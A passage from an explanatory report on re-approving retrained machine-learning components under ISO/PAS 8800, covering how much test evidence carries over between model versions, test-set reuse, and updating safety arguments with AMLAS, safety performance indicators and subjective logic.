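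One of the paper's examples shows why the translation is difficult. A car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters, the sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians respectively, which gives estimated miss probabilities of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, at least two of them will miss the same pedestrian in about 1.1 out of 100,000 encounters. If retraining then made the first sensor's network five times as likely to miss a pedestrian, the combined figure would rise to about 3.1 in 100,000. Whether that is acceptable depends on the other two sensors and on the target for the vehicle, so nobody can set a limit for one network in isolation.

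ISO's introduction partly answers this objection, because it deliberately leaves hazard and risk analysis to the vehicle-level standards. Hawkins also lists a requirement to report back to the vehicle-level developers if the AI system does not fully meet its requirements, or meets them for only some inputs. The guide's example, a stop-sign detector, converts a permitted number of missed signs per 1,000 miles into a detection rate of 95% of video frames, but it does not show the calculation, the step that Werling and colleagues find missing. They see less of a problem at Level 2 and below, where the driver can step in.

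A related complaint is that the requirements are too open. O'Brien notes that the industry has not agreed on how to meet them, including how to demonstrate that a manufacturer has reduced AI risk to an acceptable level, but also sees an advantage in companies being able to develop their own techniques. Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025) are more favourable in *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*. They welcome an approach that does more than patch AI into conventional methods, and recommend the specification as an interim solution in other industries. The drawback for retraining is that two assessors could reasonably disagree about how much testing the same update needs.

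The specification may also be hard to combine with frequent releases. Joyce and colleagues expect the interval between software changes, such as model updates, to shrink from years to months or even weeks. One researcher interviewed by Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld for their thesis said that compiling a safety case for each of thousands of updates made no sense, though the remark was about safety standards in general. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld argue that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes a sequential life cycle and suggest that future revisions add guidance for continuous development. The claim about a sequential life cycle seems overstated, since the specification has a subclause on iterative development (7.5) and the thesis's diagram contains several feedback loops.

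The time each pass through the life cycle takes is a more serious problem. If revalidation and re-approval take six weeks, a manufacturer has a reason to save up improvements for one large release. Known weaknesses then remain in vehicles for longer, and a release that combines many changes is harder to analyse.

### Use by companies and assessors

There is little public evidence of companies taking a retrained model through clause 14. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld interviewed 18 professionals, 11 of whom worked in Sweden. They found that some knew the specification, but their organisations largely lacked formal frameworks for conforming to it. The sample is too small to represent the industry. O'Brien reports that exida is working with carmakers and suppliers on AI for lane keeping and automatic emergency braking, but gives no details of individual assessments.

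Published applications of ISO/PAS 8800 concentrate on the first version of a model. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* examines how an independent assessor could evaluate a battery estimator, and tests the estimator with disturbed sensor inputs. The most severe hazard is an estimate that is too low, because the battery may then overcharge and release gas into the passenger compartment. The paper also warns that training data are valid only for the conditions in which they were collected, a particular concern for batteries because their behavior changes with age.

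Hawkins's example is closer to retraining. The developer starts with weights from a network for an autonomous truck and trains them further for a different vehicle. The guide justifies this by the similarity of the driving scenes and has the developer record the decision in a development log. The resulting network is then verified as a new component, using data from people who did not take part in development and without relying on test results from the truck.

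Some companies may be waiting for the requirements to stop changing. One interviewee in the Swedish study expected critics to find mistakes in the first version and ISO to correct them in later ones. A manufacturer that builds its retraining process around the current clause 14 may therefore have to revise that process when the full International Standard appears.

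## How much test evidence carries over to a new model version

ISO/PAS 8800 requires a manufacturer to re-approve a retrained model but does not specify how much new testing is enough. The usual statistical rule gives no credit for the old version's failure-free hours, so testing starts again from zero. Researchers have developed methods that give partial credit, but the amount depends on how confident engineers are that the new version is no worse than the old one.

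### The 3/p rule

Suppose a detector fails in a fraction p of independent trials. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the tester chooses n so that a detector with failure rate p would have only a 5% chance of passing:

e^(−np) = 0.05, so n = ln(20) / p ≈ 3/p

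Showing with 95% confidence that the probability of failure per test is below p requires about ln(20)/p, or 3/p, tests without a failure. For 99% confidence, ln(100) replaces ln(20), and the number rises to about 4.6/p. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates both figures for the failure rates in IEC 61508. The rule also works for hours of operation if failures occur at a constant average rate. A single failure raises the 95% requirement from 3/p to about 4.7/p.

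Demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the least demanding limit for SIL 3, takes 30 million failure-free hours. To accumulate them in one month (about 730 hours), a manufacturer would need about 41,000 cars running non-stop, or almost a million cars driven one hour a day.

Smaller fleets can reach the target by running for longer, but only if the software stays the same. A fleet of 10,000 vehicles running non-stop reaches it in just over four months. If the manufacturer releases a new model every month and resets the count each time, the fleet never collects more than 7.3 million hours on one version. The lowest rate it can demonstrate is then about 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, however many years it operates. Fatal accidents are rarer still. Strigini (2021) cites a calculation by the research organisation RAND that 100 vehicles would have to drive continuously for 12.5 years to demonstrate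 a rate of about 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile.

Ladkin and Littlewood point out that IEC 61508 does not require developers to demonstrate the software's own reliability statistically. The standard recommends development methods instead, but these provide less assurance for a learned component, so statistical evidence becomes more important.

### Why "proven in use" credit ends with a change

A "proven in use" argument claims that a component is reliable because it has worked well in service. Annex D of IEC 61508-7 offers what it calls initial guidelines for making this claim about existing software, based on the same mathematics as the 3/p rule. Ladkin and Littlewood consider the annex sparse and sometimes misleading, and set out stricter conditions:

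- The software's failures must follow the statistical model behind the rule, with independent trials and a constant failure probability.
- The operator must detect every failure and report no false ones.
- Future inputs must have exactly the same distribution as the recorded ones.

Their example for the last condition is software with a hidden maintenance mode. A particular combination of inputs turns the mode on, and the software then stops performing its safety function. If existing customers never send that combination but a new customer occasionally does, the long record of safe operation is weak evidence that the software will be safe for the new customer.

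The other conditions are also hard to meet for a guillotine. If the detector misses a hand but the operator pulls it back in time, nobody may record a failure. Trials are not independent either, because a print shop with good lighting and no gloves can produce a long failure-free run that is little evidence of performance in harder conditions. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, modelled this kind of doubt. As failure-free evidence accumulated, the justifiable confidence first rose and then fell towards zero, because some unreliable systems are also likely to run for long periods without an observed failure. They also found that records that don't distinguish false alarms from missed detections can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

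A failure probability applies to one set of weights, so evidence for it may not carry over when the model is retrained. According to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, IEC 61508 accepts past experience only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. ISO 26262-8 allows proven-in-use arguments for existing software components, which raise the question of whether the old record still applies to the new version. Salako and Muhammad limit their results to the period between significant updates, which include further training and a new decision threshold.

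### The case for keeping some credit

Salako and colleagues call the strict rule "too Draconian". They accept that a small change can radically reduce reliability, but they consider this rare, so they think the old record should still count as some evidence.

Bayesian inference can combine old and new evidence. Engineers assign probabilities to the possible failure rates before testing (the prior), then update them with the test results. However, they can rarely justify a probability for every possible rate, and a prior chosen for mathematical convenience may be too optimistic. In conservative Bayesian inference, engineers state only the few beliefs they can defend, then use whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the worst result.

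The method can help even without an old version. In one of Salako and colleagues' examples, a company is 90% confident that its autonomous vehicle causes at most 10⁻¹⁰ fatal accidents per mile, and wants to be 95% confident that the rate is at most 10⁻⁸. It needs 75.5 million failure-free miles, compared with 300 million under the 3/p rule. The reduction comes entirely from the initial 90% confidence, which the company has to justify by other means.

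To use the old version's record, engineers need a belief about the change itself. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, express it as a probability c that the new system is no worse than the existing one. In the simplest case, engineers know exactly how often the old system fails when needed. If the new system is no worse, the most pessimistic assumption is that it fails equally often. If it is worse, it might fail every time:

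worst-case expected failure probability = c × old failure probability + (1 − c) × 1

With an old failure probability of 0.001 and c = 90%, the result is about 0.1, a hundred times the old figure. In the next table, engineers have only 99% confidence that the old system's failure probability is at most 0.001. The table lists worst-case expected failure probabilities for the new system, taken from the paper's tables and formula.

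| Confidence that the new system is no worse | Before new tests | After 10 failure-free tests | After 1,000 failure-free tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.011 | 0.0014 | 0.0010 |
| 99% | 0.021 | 0.0017 | 0.0010 |
| 90% | 0.111 | 0.0051 | 0.0010 |

Doubt about the change makes a tenfold difference before testing but almost none after 1,000 tests, because a very unreliable system would have failed by then. But no amount of testing brings the figure below 0.001, the limit the engineers were willing to claim for the old system. To claim a lower figure, they need a reason to believe that both systems might never fail. That belief may be plausible for a simple reactor shutdown program, but not for a network that interprets camera images.

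Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the old system's probabilities as the prior for the new one, because the result can be too optimistic even when the new version is certainly no worse. Suppose engineers believe that the old detector fails on either 10% or 0.1% of demands, with equal probability. If they assume the same for the new detector, 20 failure-free tests reduce its expected failure probability to 1.2%. Now suppose retraining would lower a 10% failure rate to 5% and leave a 0.1% rate unchanged. The new detector is no worse in either case, but the same tests reduce its expected failure probability only to 1.4%, because a detector that fails on 5% of demands is more likely to pass 20 tests than one that fails on 10%.

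### How doubt affects the amount of new testing

Counterintuitively, early versions of this method reduced confidence in the new version as failure-free experience with the old one grew beyond a certain point. This happened because the assumption that the new version is probably no worse allowed for the exceptions being exactly the cases where the old version was excellent.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, avoid this with a stronger assumption. They suppose that the new version is no worse with probability φ, whatever the old version's true failure rate. If the old version has an unlimited failure-free record, the worst-case confidence that the new version meets a limit p after n failure-free trials is approximately:

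confidence = φ / (φ + (1 − φ) × e^(−np))

Setting the confidence to 95% and solving for n gives the amount of new testing required. The table gives the results for a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, with each hour treated as a trial.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse (φ) | New failure-free hours needed | Time for 10,000 vehicles running non-stop |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0 | none |
| 90% | 7.5 million | 1.0 months |
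| 80% | 15.6 million | 2.1 months |
| 50% | 29.4 million | 4.0 months |
| No credit (3/p rule) | 30 million | 4.1 months |

The formula applies when φ exceeds the confidence engineers already had in each version for other reasons. At φ = 90%, a fleet of 10,000 vehicles could almost gather evidence fast enough for monthly releases. At φ = 50%, the old record is of almost no use.

For some changes, it is easy to defend the assumption that the new version fails only where the old one also failed. This should hold, for example, if engineers add an independent monitor that can only trigger additional stops. Retraining a network gives no such guarantee because it can introduce negative flips, which are failures that the old version did not have.

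The manufacturer could instead estimate φ from its record of earlier retrainings. Suppose it has retrained the hand detector 20 times and never made it worse. A simple estimate, which adds one success and one failure to the record, gives φ = 21/22, or about 95%, so the manufacturer would need no new testing. A cautious estimate, which uses the same reasoning as the 3/p rule, gives 86%, so the manufacturer would need about 11 million hours of testing. To support 95% on the cautious estimate, it would need 59 successful retrainings in a row, which would take almost five years at one a month. It would also have to know that none of them had made the detector worse, and it already finds that hard to establish for the current one.

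The latest work has not settled how much test evidence carries over to a retrained model. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) lists retraining among the changes that make old evidence uncertain, and criticises reusing all of it or none. However, its worked example changes only the season, not the vehicle, and the paper leaves software updates to future work. The example assumes 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter, partly because adverse scenarios fall from 14% of the total in winter to 9% in summer. On that basis, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones.

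### Keeping evidence for the parts that did not change

Manufacturers can reduce testing further by testing components separately. Werling and colleagues use the term "approval trap" for the attempt to prove safety by driving the whole vehicle. Testing the previous section's braking system (camera, lidar and radar) as a black box would take about 100,000 pedestrian encounters, compared with the 1,000 used to test the sensors separately.

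If the manufacturer retrains only the camera's network, the lidar and radar results remain valid, and the manufacturer repeats the 1,000 encounters for the camera alone. But this is enough only if the sensors fail independently. If the retrained camera now misses pedestrians in the same heavy rain that degrades the lidar's performance, the combined failure probability could be much higher even though the camera's score is unchanged. The manufacturer therefore needs to test the sensors on the same encounters and check how often they fail together.

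Another approach is to divide the evidence by driving situation. *CUBICS* (2026) uses separate failure probabilities for different situations instead of one rate per mile. This helps the developer of a retrained model find where performance has changed, but every situation still needs testing because nearly all the weights affect the model's behavior in every situation.

### Why reusing a test set weakens it

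Laboratory tests are cheaper than driving, and a manufacturer will want to use the same labelled images for every release. The results become less reliable each time the manufacturer uses them to decide what to release or how to improve the model.

Suppose a manufacturer trains 20 versions of a hand detector that each miss 1% of hands but make their mistakes independently. On a test set of 1,000 hands, each version misses about ten on average, but the best of the 20 will typically miss only about five. If the manufacturer releases that version and reports its score, the reported miss rate will be about half the true one. The problem is worse if developers add the missed images to the training data, because the next version can then pass the test by learning those images.

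A larger test set can compensate for repeated use. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, calculate how many labelled examples a developer needs to test a series of models:

n = (ln(1/δ) + ln(k)) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the acceptable error in the measured accuracy, and δ is the acceptable chance that any result is off by more than ε. The value of k depends on how the developers use the test set. It is 1 for a single model and 32 for 32 models whose results stay hidden from the developers. If the developers learn after each test whether the model passed, they can use that information to choose the next model. In that case k is 2³², because the test has to be reliable for every possible sequence of 32 passes and failures.

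The middle column of the table uses an error of one percentage point and a δ of 0.0001, as in the paper. The last column applies the same reasoning to the 3/p rule, to show a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence.

| Use of the test set | Labelled examples to measure accuracy | Failure-free examples to limit the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 release | 46,000 | 3,000 |
| 32 releases, results hidden from developers | 63,000 | 6,500 |
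| 32 releases, developers learn each result | 157,000 | 25,000 |

Using the same accuracy test set for 32 releases instead of 1 requires only about 40% more examples if the results stay hidden from developers, but more than three times as many if developers see them. Even so, one large test set needs far fewer examples than 32 fresh ones, which would need about 2 million in total at the same reliability.

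In the system Renggli and colleagues built, a separate team can hold the test set and receive the results. After a set number of tests, the system requests a new test set and lets the developers use the old one for development. Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month practical, since two to four engineers can produce that many in a day at two seconds per label. Safety labels may take much longer, especially if two people mark each image and a third checks a sample. An error of one percentage point is also too coarse for rare failures. The braking network in the previous section missed between 1.5 and 3.9 people per 1,000, a difference of only 0.24 percentage points.

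### What different tests can show

No single test answers every question about a new version, so manufacturers combine several.

| Test | What it can establish | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Regression suite | Known cases still work | Cannot give a failure rate, because engineers chose the cases |
| Paired test | Where the old and new versions differ | Does not find errors that both versions make |
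| Simulation | Behaviour in rare or dangerous situations | Depends on how realistic the simulator is |
| Shadow operation | Decisions on current, real inputs | The new version's decisions have no consequences |

A **regression suite** is a set of cases the product must handle, often including every failure found so far. For the guillotine, it might include blue gloves, dirty lenses and dim light. A failure is clear evidence of a problem that engineers can investigate immediately. But passing 5,000 selected cases does not support a claim under the 3/p rule, because the cases are not a random sample of what the machine will encounter.

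**Paired tests** run both versions on the same inputs. In the earlier example of 10,000 images, retraining corrected 250 errors and introduced 150. The standard error of the accuracy difference is about 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.29 if each version had its own 10,000 images, so pairing achieves the same precision with about half as many images. Pairing also reduces labelling. If the detector can only answer "hand" or "no hand", the versions disagree on just those 400 images, and people need to label only those to find out which version is right. Renggli and colleagues use this in their system, which can reject a model if it changes more than 10% of the old predictions. Such comparisons, together with other shortcuts, reduce the number of labels they need by up to a factor of 100.

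Pairing also lets the manufacturer reuse the old version's safety record without assuming that the new version is no worse. Any hand the new version misses is either one the old version also missed or a newly missed one, so the new miss rate is at most the old miss rate plus the rate of newly missed hands. Suppose the old version has 30 million failure-free hours, and the manufacturer replays another 30 million hours of recordings, not used in training, through both versions. If engineers check every disagreement and find no newly missed hands, they can claim a miss rate below 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour with at least 90% confidence. This requires no labels where the versions agree and exposes nobody to a blade controlled by the new version. The recordings still have to represent future use, and a single newly missed hand weakens the claim.

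Replaying old recordings through a new model version is less conclusive for cars, because the car's actions affect what happens next. If the old version braked for a pedestrian, the recording does not show what would have happened if the new version had kept driving.

Salako and Muhammad describe how researchers use simulation to reconstruct the path a car would have taken and model how other road users might have responded, but note that the answer depends on the model and may not be definitive. Simulation also allows engineers to repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times with small variations. BMW estimates the remaining risk of its automated driving system by simulating hazardous scenarios with measured uncertainties in the system and its surroundings. After retraining, the manufacturer may be able to reuse the scenarios but has to measure the network's errors again. Thirty million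 simulated hours without a failure establish a failure rate in the simulator, but that rate applies to the road only if the simulator represents traffic and sensor images accurately.

**Shadow operation** runs the new version in the product alongside the old one, which stays in control. The new version receives current inputs, including types of gloves or vehicles missing from old recordings. A fleet of 41,000 vehicles running non-stop could give it 30 million hours in a month, before it controls anything. But engineers have to find out which decisions were right. Salako and Muhammad explain that later observations can settle this if no intervention has altered the outcome. If the old version braked and nothing happened, that does not prove braking was necessary. Cases that both versions missed are even harder to identify, because the versions don't disagree.

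After these tests, the manufacturer can still release the new version to a small part of the fleet first. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) propose using safe operation at each stage to justify the next, while keeping the risk acceptable throughout. The stages can't grow too quickly because, without other evidence, a system that has run for a million hours without a failure has only about an even chance of running another million without one. If the manufacturer replaces the model every month, it may have to start the next release before the previous one has reached the whole fleet.

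## Updating the assurance argument after a retraining

New test results count as evidence that a retrained product is safe only if engineers connect them to the right safety claims. The assurance argument records these connections, so engineers can use it to identify which claims relied on the old model and what new evidence those claims need. For this search to be reliable, the argument has to state its assumptions and identify the model version behind each result.

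### The parts of an argument and how to trace a change

Engineers often draw safety arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has a symbol for each kind of element. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "the detector finds stop signs reliably enough". A strategy explains how narrower claims together support a broader one, for example by taking the safety requirements one at a time. Context specifies what a claim refers to, such as the type of road. An assumption is something the argument relies on without proving, such as that the brakes work as specified. Evidence is a document or result, such as a test report, that directly supports a claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar notation with only three elements (claims, arguments and evidence).

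If a test report no longer applies, engineers follow its links up to the claims it supported. If a requirement or a piece of context changes, they follow the links down to everything that depends on it. A claim that has lost its test report may still be true of the new version, but nobody has yet shown that it is. If a new test supports the claim equally well, the claims above it usually need no further work.

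Software can follow the links automatically. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes a method that marks each element of an argument for reuse, recheck or revision. Kokaly, Salay and colleagues (2017) report that their approach finds every affected element but also flags some unaffected ones, and offer six techniques for reducing these false alarms. The approach presumably finds every affected element only if the recorded links are complete.

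The example below uses similar marks. "Kept" means an element still applies, "recheck" means someone has to check whether it does, and "void" means it describes the old version or an outdated fact and needs replacing.

### A stop-sign detector and its requirements

The BSI guide by Hawkins builds an argument for a neural network that detects stop signs for a self-driving vehicle. The network has three safety requirements:

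- It must detect stop signs on the planned path in 95% of video frames when the sign is within 80 metres.
- It must rarely report a stop sign where there is none. The wording is ambiguous, but the limit appears to be 1% of frames.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The vehicle's top speed and worst-case braking determine how early it has to detect a sign. False detections can cause rear-end collisions, and a misplaced sign could make the vehicle obey an instruction meant for another road.

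Developers cannot train a network directly on these requirements, so the guide translates them into a minimum mean average precision of 0.90. This score ranges from 0 to 1 and depends on how many signs the network finds, how many of its detections are correct and how closely its boxes fit the signs. The network must reach 0.90 across specified levels of rain, fog, glare, daylight, obstruction and damage to the sign.

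Five further requirements apply to the data. The developer starts with about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign from German roads, removes signs that do not exist in the UK, and adds synthetic images because too few show heavy rain. The developer then trains many candidate networks and selects one, called Model 3b. In verification, Model 3b keeps a score of 0.90 with simulated haze up to a strength of 0.5.

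### Retraining the detector for a new sign

To extend the example, suppose Britain introduces a red octagonal sign that tells drivers to stop only when a tram is coming. The developer adds images of the sign to the training data and retrains the network. If the new network mistakes a stop sign for a tram sign, the car may drive through a junction without stopping. The opposite mistake makes the car stop unnecessarily.

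| Element of the argument | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of 80 metres and 1.2 metres | Kept | The vehicle and its brakes are the same |
| Limit on false detections | Recheck | Nobody considered such a similar sign when setting it |
| Claim that a score of 0.90 satisfies all three safety requirements | Recheck | The new network may make a different mix of errors |
| List of weather, light and damage conditions | Kept | The operating conditions are the same |
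| Definition of UK signs, from regulations of 2016 | Void | It omits the tram sign |
| Comparison of the cameras behind the old images and on the vehicle | Kept | Neither camera has changed |
| Label checks on the old images | Kept | The correct labels are the same |
| Check that all types of sign have equal numbers of images | Void | There is now another type |
| Check that the images cover all conditions | Recheck | The tram sign needs its own images |
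| Reasons for the type of network | Recheck | It now has to separate two similar signs |
| Reasons for selecting Model 3b | Void | Retraining produces new candidates |
| Test and verification results | Void | They describe Model 3b |
| Verification images | Recheck | The old images are still correct, but none shows a tram sign |
| Claim that the network meets its safety requirements | Recheck | The test results that supported it are void |

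Some evidence remains partly valid after retraining. The guide requires the network to detect stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. If the developer measured human drivers for this comparison, those measurements still apply, and the developer only has to retest the network.

A new measurement is not enough to support the claim about the score of 0.90. Suppose every test image shows a stop sign within 80 metres. A network that found 92% of the signs, fitted its boxes well and made no false detections would score about 0.92. It would pass the 0.90 threshold but fail the 95% requirement. The guide requires the developer to justify the threshold, but a justification based on Model 3b's errors may not hold for its successor. Measuring detection, false alarms and position separately would avoid the problem.

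Covering all the conditions is difficult. The guide lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of daylight, obstruction and damage, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. The guide requires only the viable ones, but dividing the original dataset equally gives about 1,200 images per type of sign, so the developer will probably need synthetic images of the tram sign as well.

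The new argument also needs a claim that the network detects tram signs reliably enough, which the table lacks. The limits for this claim have to come from a new hazard analysis of the vehicle, which should include what happens if the car recognises the sign but not the tram. Tracing links through the old argument will not reveal the missing claim, because nothing in that argument refers to tram signs.

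### AMLAS and partial reassessment

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the University of York's method for building such arguments. The method has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. At each stage, engineers produce evidence and use it to fill in an argument pattern, a reusable argument with gaps for the project's details.

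The patterns separate the claim that a requirement is right from the claim that the model satisfies it, which is useful after retraining. In the example, the 80-metre limit still holds because it depends on the vehicle, but the claim that the network meets the limit is no longer supported.

AMLAS requires developers to repeat the deployment stage whenever they update the component. In this stage, they integrate the new model, test the whole system in realistic scenarios, log the errors they expect from the model, and show that the system can tolerate them. For the retrained detector, the log should now include stop signs that the network reads as tram signs. The old safeguards may not cover this error, because a car that copes with briefly missed signs by ignoring gaps of a few frames can't cope with a sign that the network misreads all the way to the junction.

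According to Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2023), current practice would require developers to repeat the other five stages in full for every small retraining. This would be expensive. They propose planning the retraining and the reassessment together, so that developers retrain only part of the network and reassess only part of the argument. Developers might then not need new checks on old data or on frozen parts of the model.

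The proposal is convincing for data, since the old stop-sign labels remain correct. It is weaker for frozen layers, because freezing them does not limit how many images the update affects. Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet have a strategy for partly reassessing incrementally trained models. They also expect people, not software, to judge the impact of each change.

AMLAS was designed mainly for models trained offline on labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to systems that learn by trial and error, replacing AMLAS's three datasets with plans for training, internal testing and verification. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* criticises AMLAS for relying on manual work and giving limited support for learning in service.

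### Modular arguments and their contracts

Engineers can limit how far a change spreads by dividing the argument into modules. Each module covers one part of the system and has a contract with the others. The contract lists what the module guarantees and under what assumptions.

In the stop-sign example, one program prepares the camera images and can reject those that are too dark or noisy. The detector's module assumes that this program works, and guarantees the three safety requirements for the remaining images. In the module for the vehicle's decisions, the argument that the car will stop in time relies on that guarantee. If the retrained detector still satisfies the contract, engineers can keep that argument. But the tram sign requires an extra guarantee, so the decision module has to change too.

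This depends on the contract containing everything the other modules need. The 95% requirement applies to frames, not to signs. At 50 km/h and 30 frames per second, the car records about 170 frames over the last 80 metres. If the detector has an independent 5% chance of missing each frame, it will almost never miss ten in a row. But a retrained detector could recognise 19 signs in every frame and misread the twentieth, a faded one, in all of them. It would still meet the 95% requirement, and the car would drive past one stop sign in 20. The contract should therefore also limit how often the detector misses a sign altogether.

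Contracts are also useful when the parts of a system change in service. *Design-time Specification of Dynamic Modular Safety Cases* (Gallina, Cârlan and colleagues, 2022) covers groups of vehicles or robots that combine their services in new ways. There are too many possible combinations to assure each one in advance, so the paper specifies safety-case modules at design time to support an assessment while the system runs.

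### Dynamic safety cases

A dynamic safety case is one that the developer keeps updating with data from the product in service. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for periodic re-evaluation of the argument, but a dynamic safety case can also be updated as soon as a relevant measurement changes.

One tool for updating the assurance argument is the safety performance indicator (SPI), which the standard UL 4600 introduced for autonomous vehicles. An SPI is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a specific claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt. For a stop-sign detector, an SPI might be the share of stop signs on the car's map that the network fails to detect. Picardi and colleagues suggest a similar check for false detections. For example, a detected 30 mph sign is suspect if the car's GPS position shows that it is on a motorway, where such a sign is unlikely.

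Lagging indicators count harm or failures that have already happened, such as accidents. Leading indicators, such as a rise in low-confidence detections, are meant to give warning beforehand. In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy choose what to monitor by looking for ways the safety argument's claims could fail in service and identifying measurements that would expose each failure.

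Engineers still have to interpret a violation. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) calls for a root cause analysis, which may lead engineers to recalibrate a threshold that rested on a poor assumption or to restructure the argument. For example, if an automated truck that must not operate in heavy snow often fails to detect it, the developer might need better sensors or a narrower operational design domain, and would have to change the argument accordingly.

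Software can raise other flags without data from the road. In a machine-checkable argument, each element links to the engineering records it relies on, and software checks that they agree. If the verification report refers to Model 3b but the release contains a newer network, the software can flag the report and every claim above it. It can also detect a missing test or an outdated requirement, but it cannot determine whether a score of 0.90 is high enough.

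*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes a system that combines checkable arguments and SPIs to manage the safety cases of frontier models. The system helps people write the first version of a safety case, then partly automates later revisions. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated it on a template for arguing that a model's offensive cyber capabilities do not pose an unacceptable risk.

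Suppose that such an argument relies on a model solving fewer than 10% of a set of hacking tasks. A fine-tuned version that solves 15% would violate the indicator, and the system would flag the claim for the people who decide on the release. Better attack tools could have the same effect without retraining. The demonstration used a template, so it does not show how well the system would work at a company with frequent releases. Cârlan and colleagues also caution that the first argument may be wrong, which is a particular concern for the most severe risks. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the wider debate about safety cases for frontier AI is still young.

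Lee and colleagues point out that when a company builds a product on another company's model, the supplier may update the model without notice. The product's owner then has nothing to trigger an impact analysis unless its own indicators detect the change.

### Updating confidence with subjective logic

An ordinary SPI either casts doubt on a claim or leaves it alone. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, instead adjust the confidence in a claim as data arrive. Subjective logic expresses an opinion about a claim as three numbers that add up to 1. With r favourable and s unfavourable observations, they are:

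belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

One example is a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before release it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. The uncertainty was then increased to allow for doubts about the quality of the test data.

In operation, the method processes ten video frames at a time. A frame violates the SPI if the network misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. The method adds the ten results to the earlier evidence. If any frame violates the SPI, the method also moves part of the belief to disbelief, in proportion to the belief that the SPI has failed.

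An invented example shows how strong this penalty is. Belief starts at 0.95, based on 95 favourable and 3 unfavourable observations, and one of the next ten frames violates the SPI. Adding these ten results to the counts lowers belief to 0.945. If the penalty then moves one-twelfth of that belief, belief drops to 0.867. Returning to 0.95 takes another 190 frames without a violation.

Herd and Heinemann ran the method in a driving simulator. Belief dropped and recovered slowly in a scenario with violations, and rose gradually in one without them. A short scenario at night left considerable uncertainty because it supplied too little evidence. The simulator provided the exact position of every cone, which a car on a real road would not have. The method also treats successive groups of frames as independent, although they may show the same cones from slightly different positions.

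Herd and Heinemann deliberately sacrifice exact probability for a fast response to violations, so the resulting belief does not estimate how often the network fails. This tradeoff also makes recovery slower as evidence accumulates. With 100,000 earlier observations instead of 98, the same single violation would take about 158,000 clean frames to offset. After retraining, the developer should restart the calculation from the new network's test results, since the accumulated observations come from the old one.

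### Can automatic updates keep an argument sound?

Automation can update the numbers in an argument without anyone re-examining its reasoning. The traffic-cone example has this weakness. A network that missed two out of five cones in every frame would never violate the SPI, because it would always miss fewer than half. It would find only 60% of the cones, far below the 95.66% that supports the original claim, yet belief in the claim would rise with every group of frames. Retraining could cause such a decline while the dashboard showed growing confidence.

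Part of the remedy is to make people look for reasons the argument might be wrong. Assurance 2.0, the approach used in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, records such reasons as "defeaters", which developers must refute or accept as remaining risks. For the retrained stop-sign detector, one defeater would be that it reads faded stop signs as tram signs. Software could block the release until somebody answers this defeater, but a person has to think of it first. The same paper notes that maintaining arguments by hand is slow and prone to inconsistencies. Automating version checks and link tracing would leave engineers more time to look for defeaters.

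Indicators are also slow to reveal rare harm. The earlier fleet of 10,000 vehicles, running non-stop with one dangerous failure per 10 million hours, has about an 83% chance of at most one failure in a month. If a retrained model triples the failure rate, that chance is still about 36%, so a month with at most one failure does not show that the update was safe.

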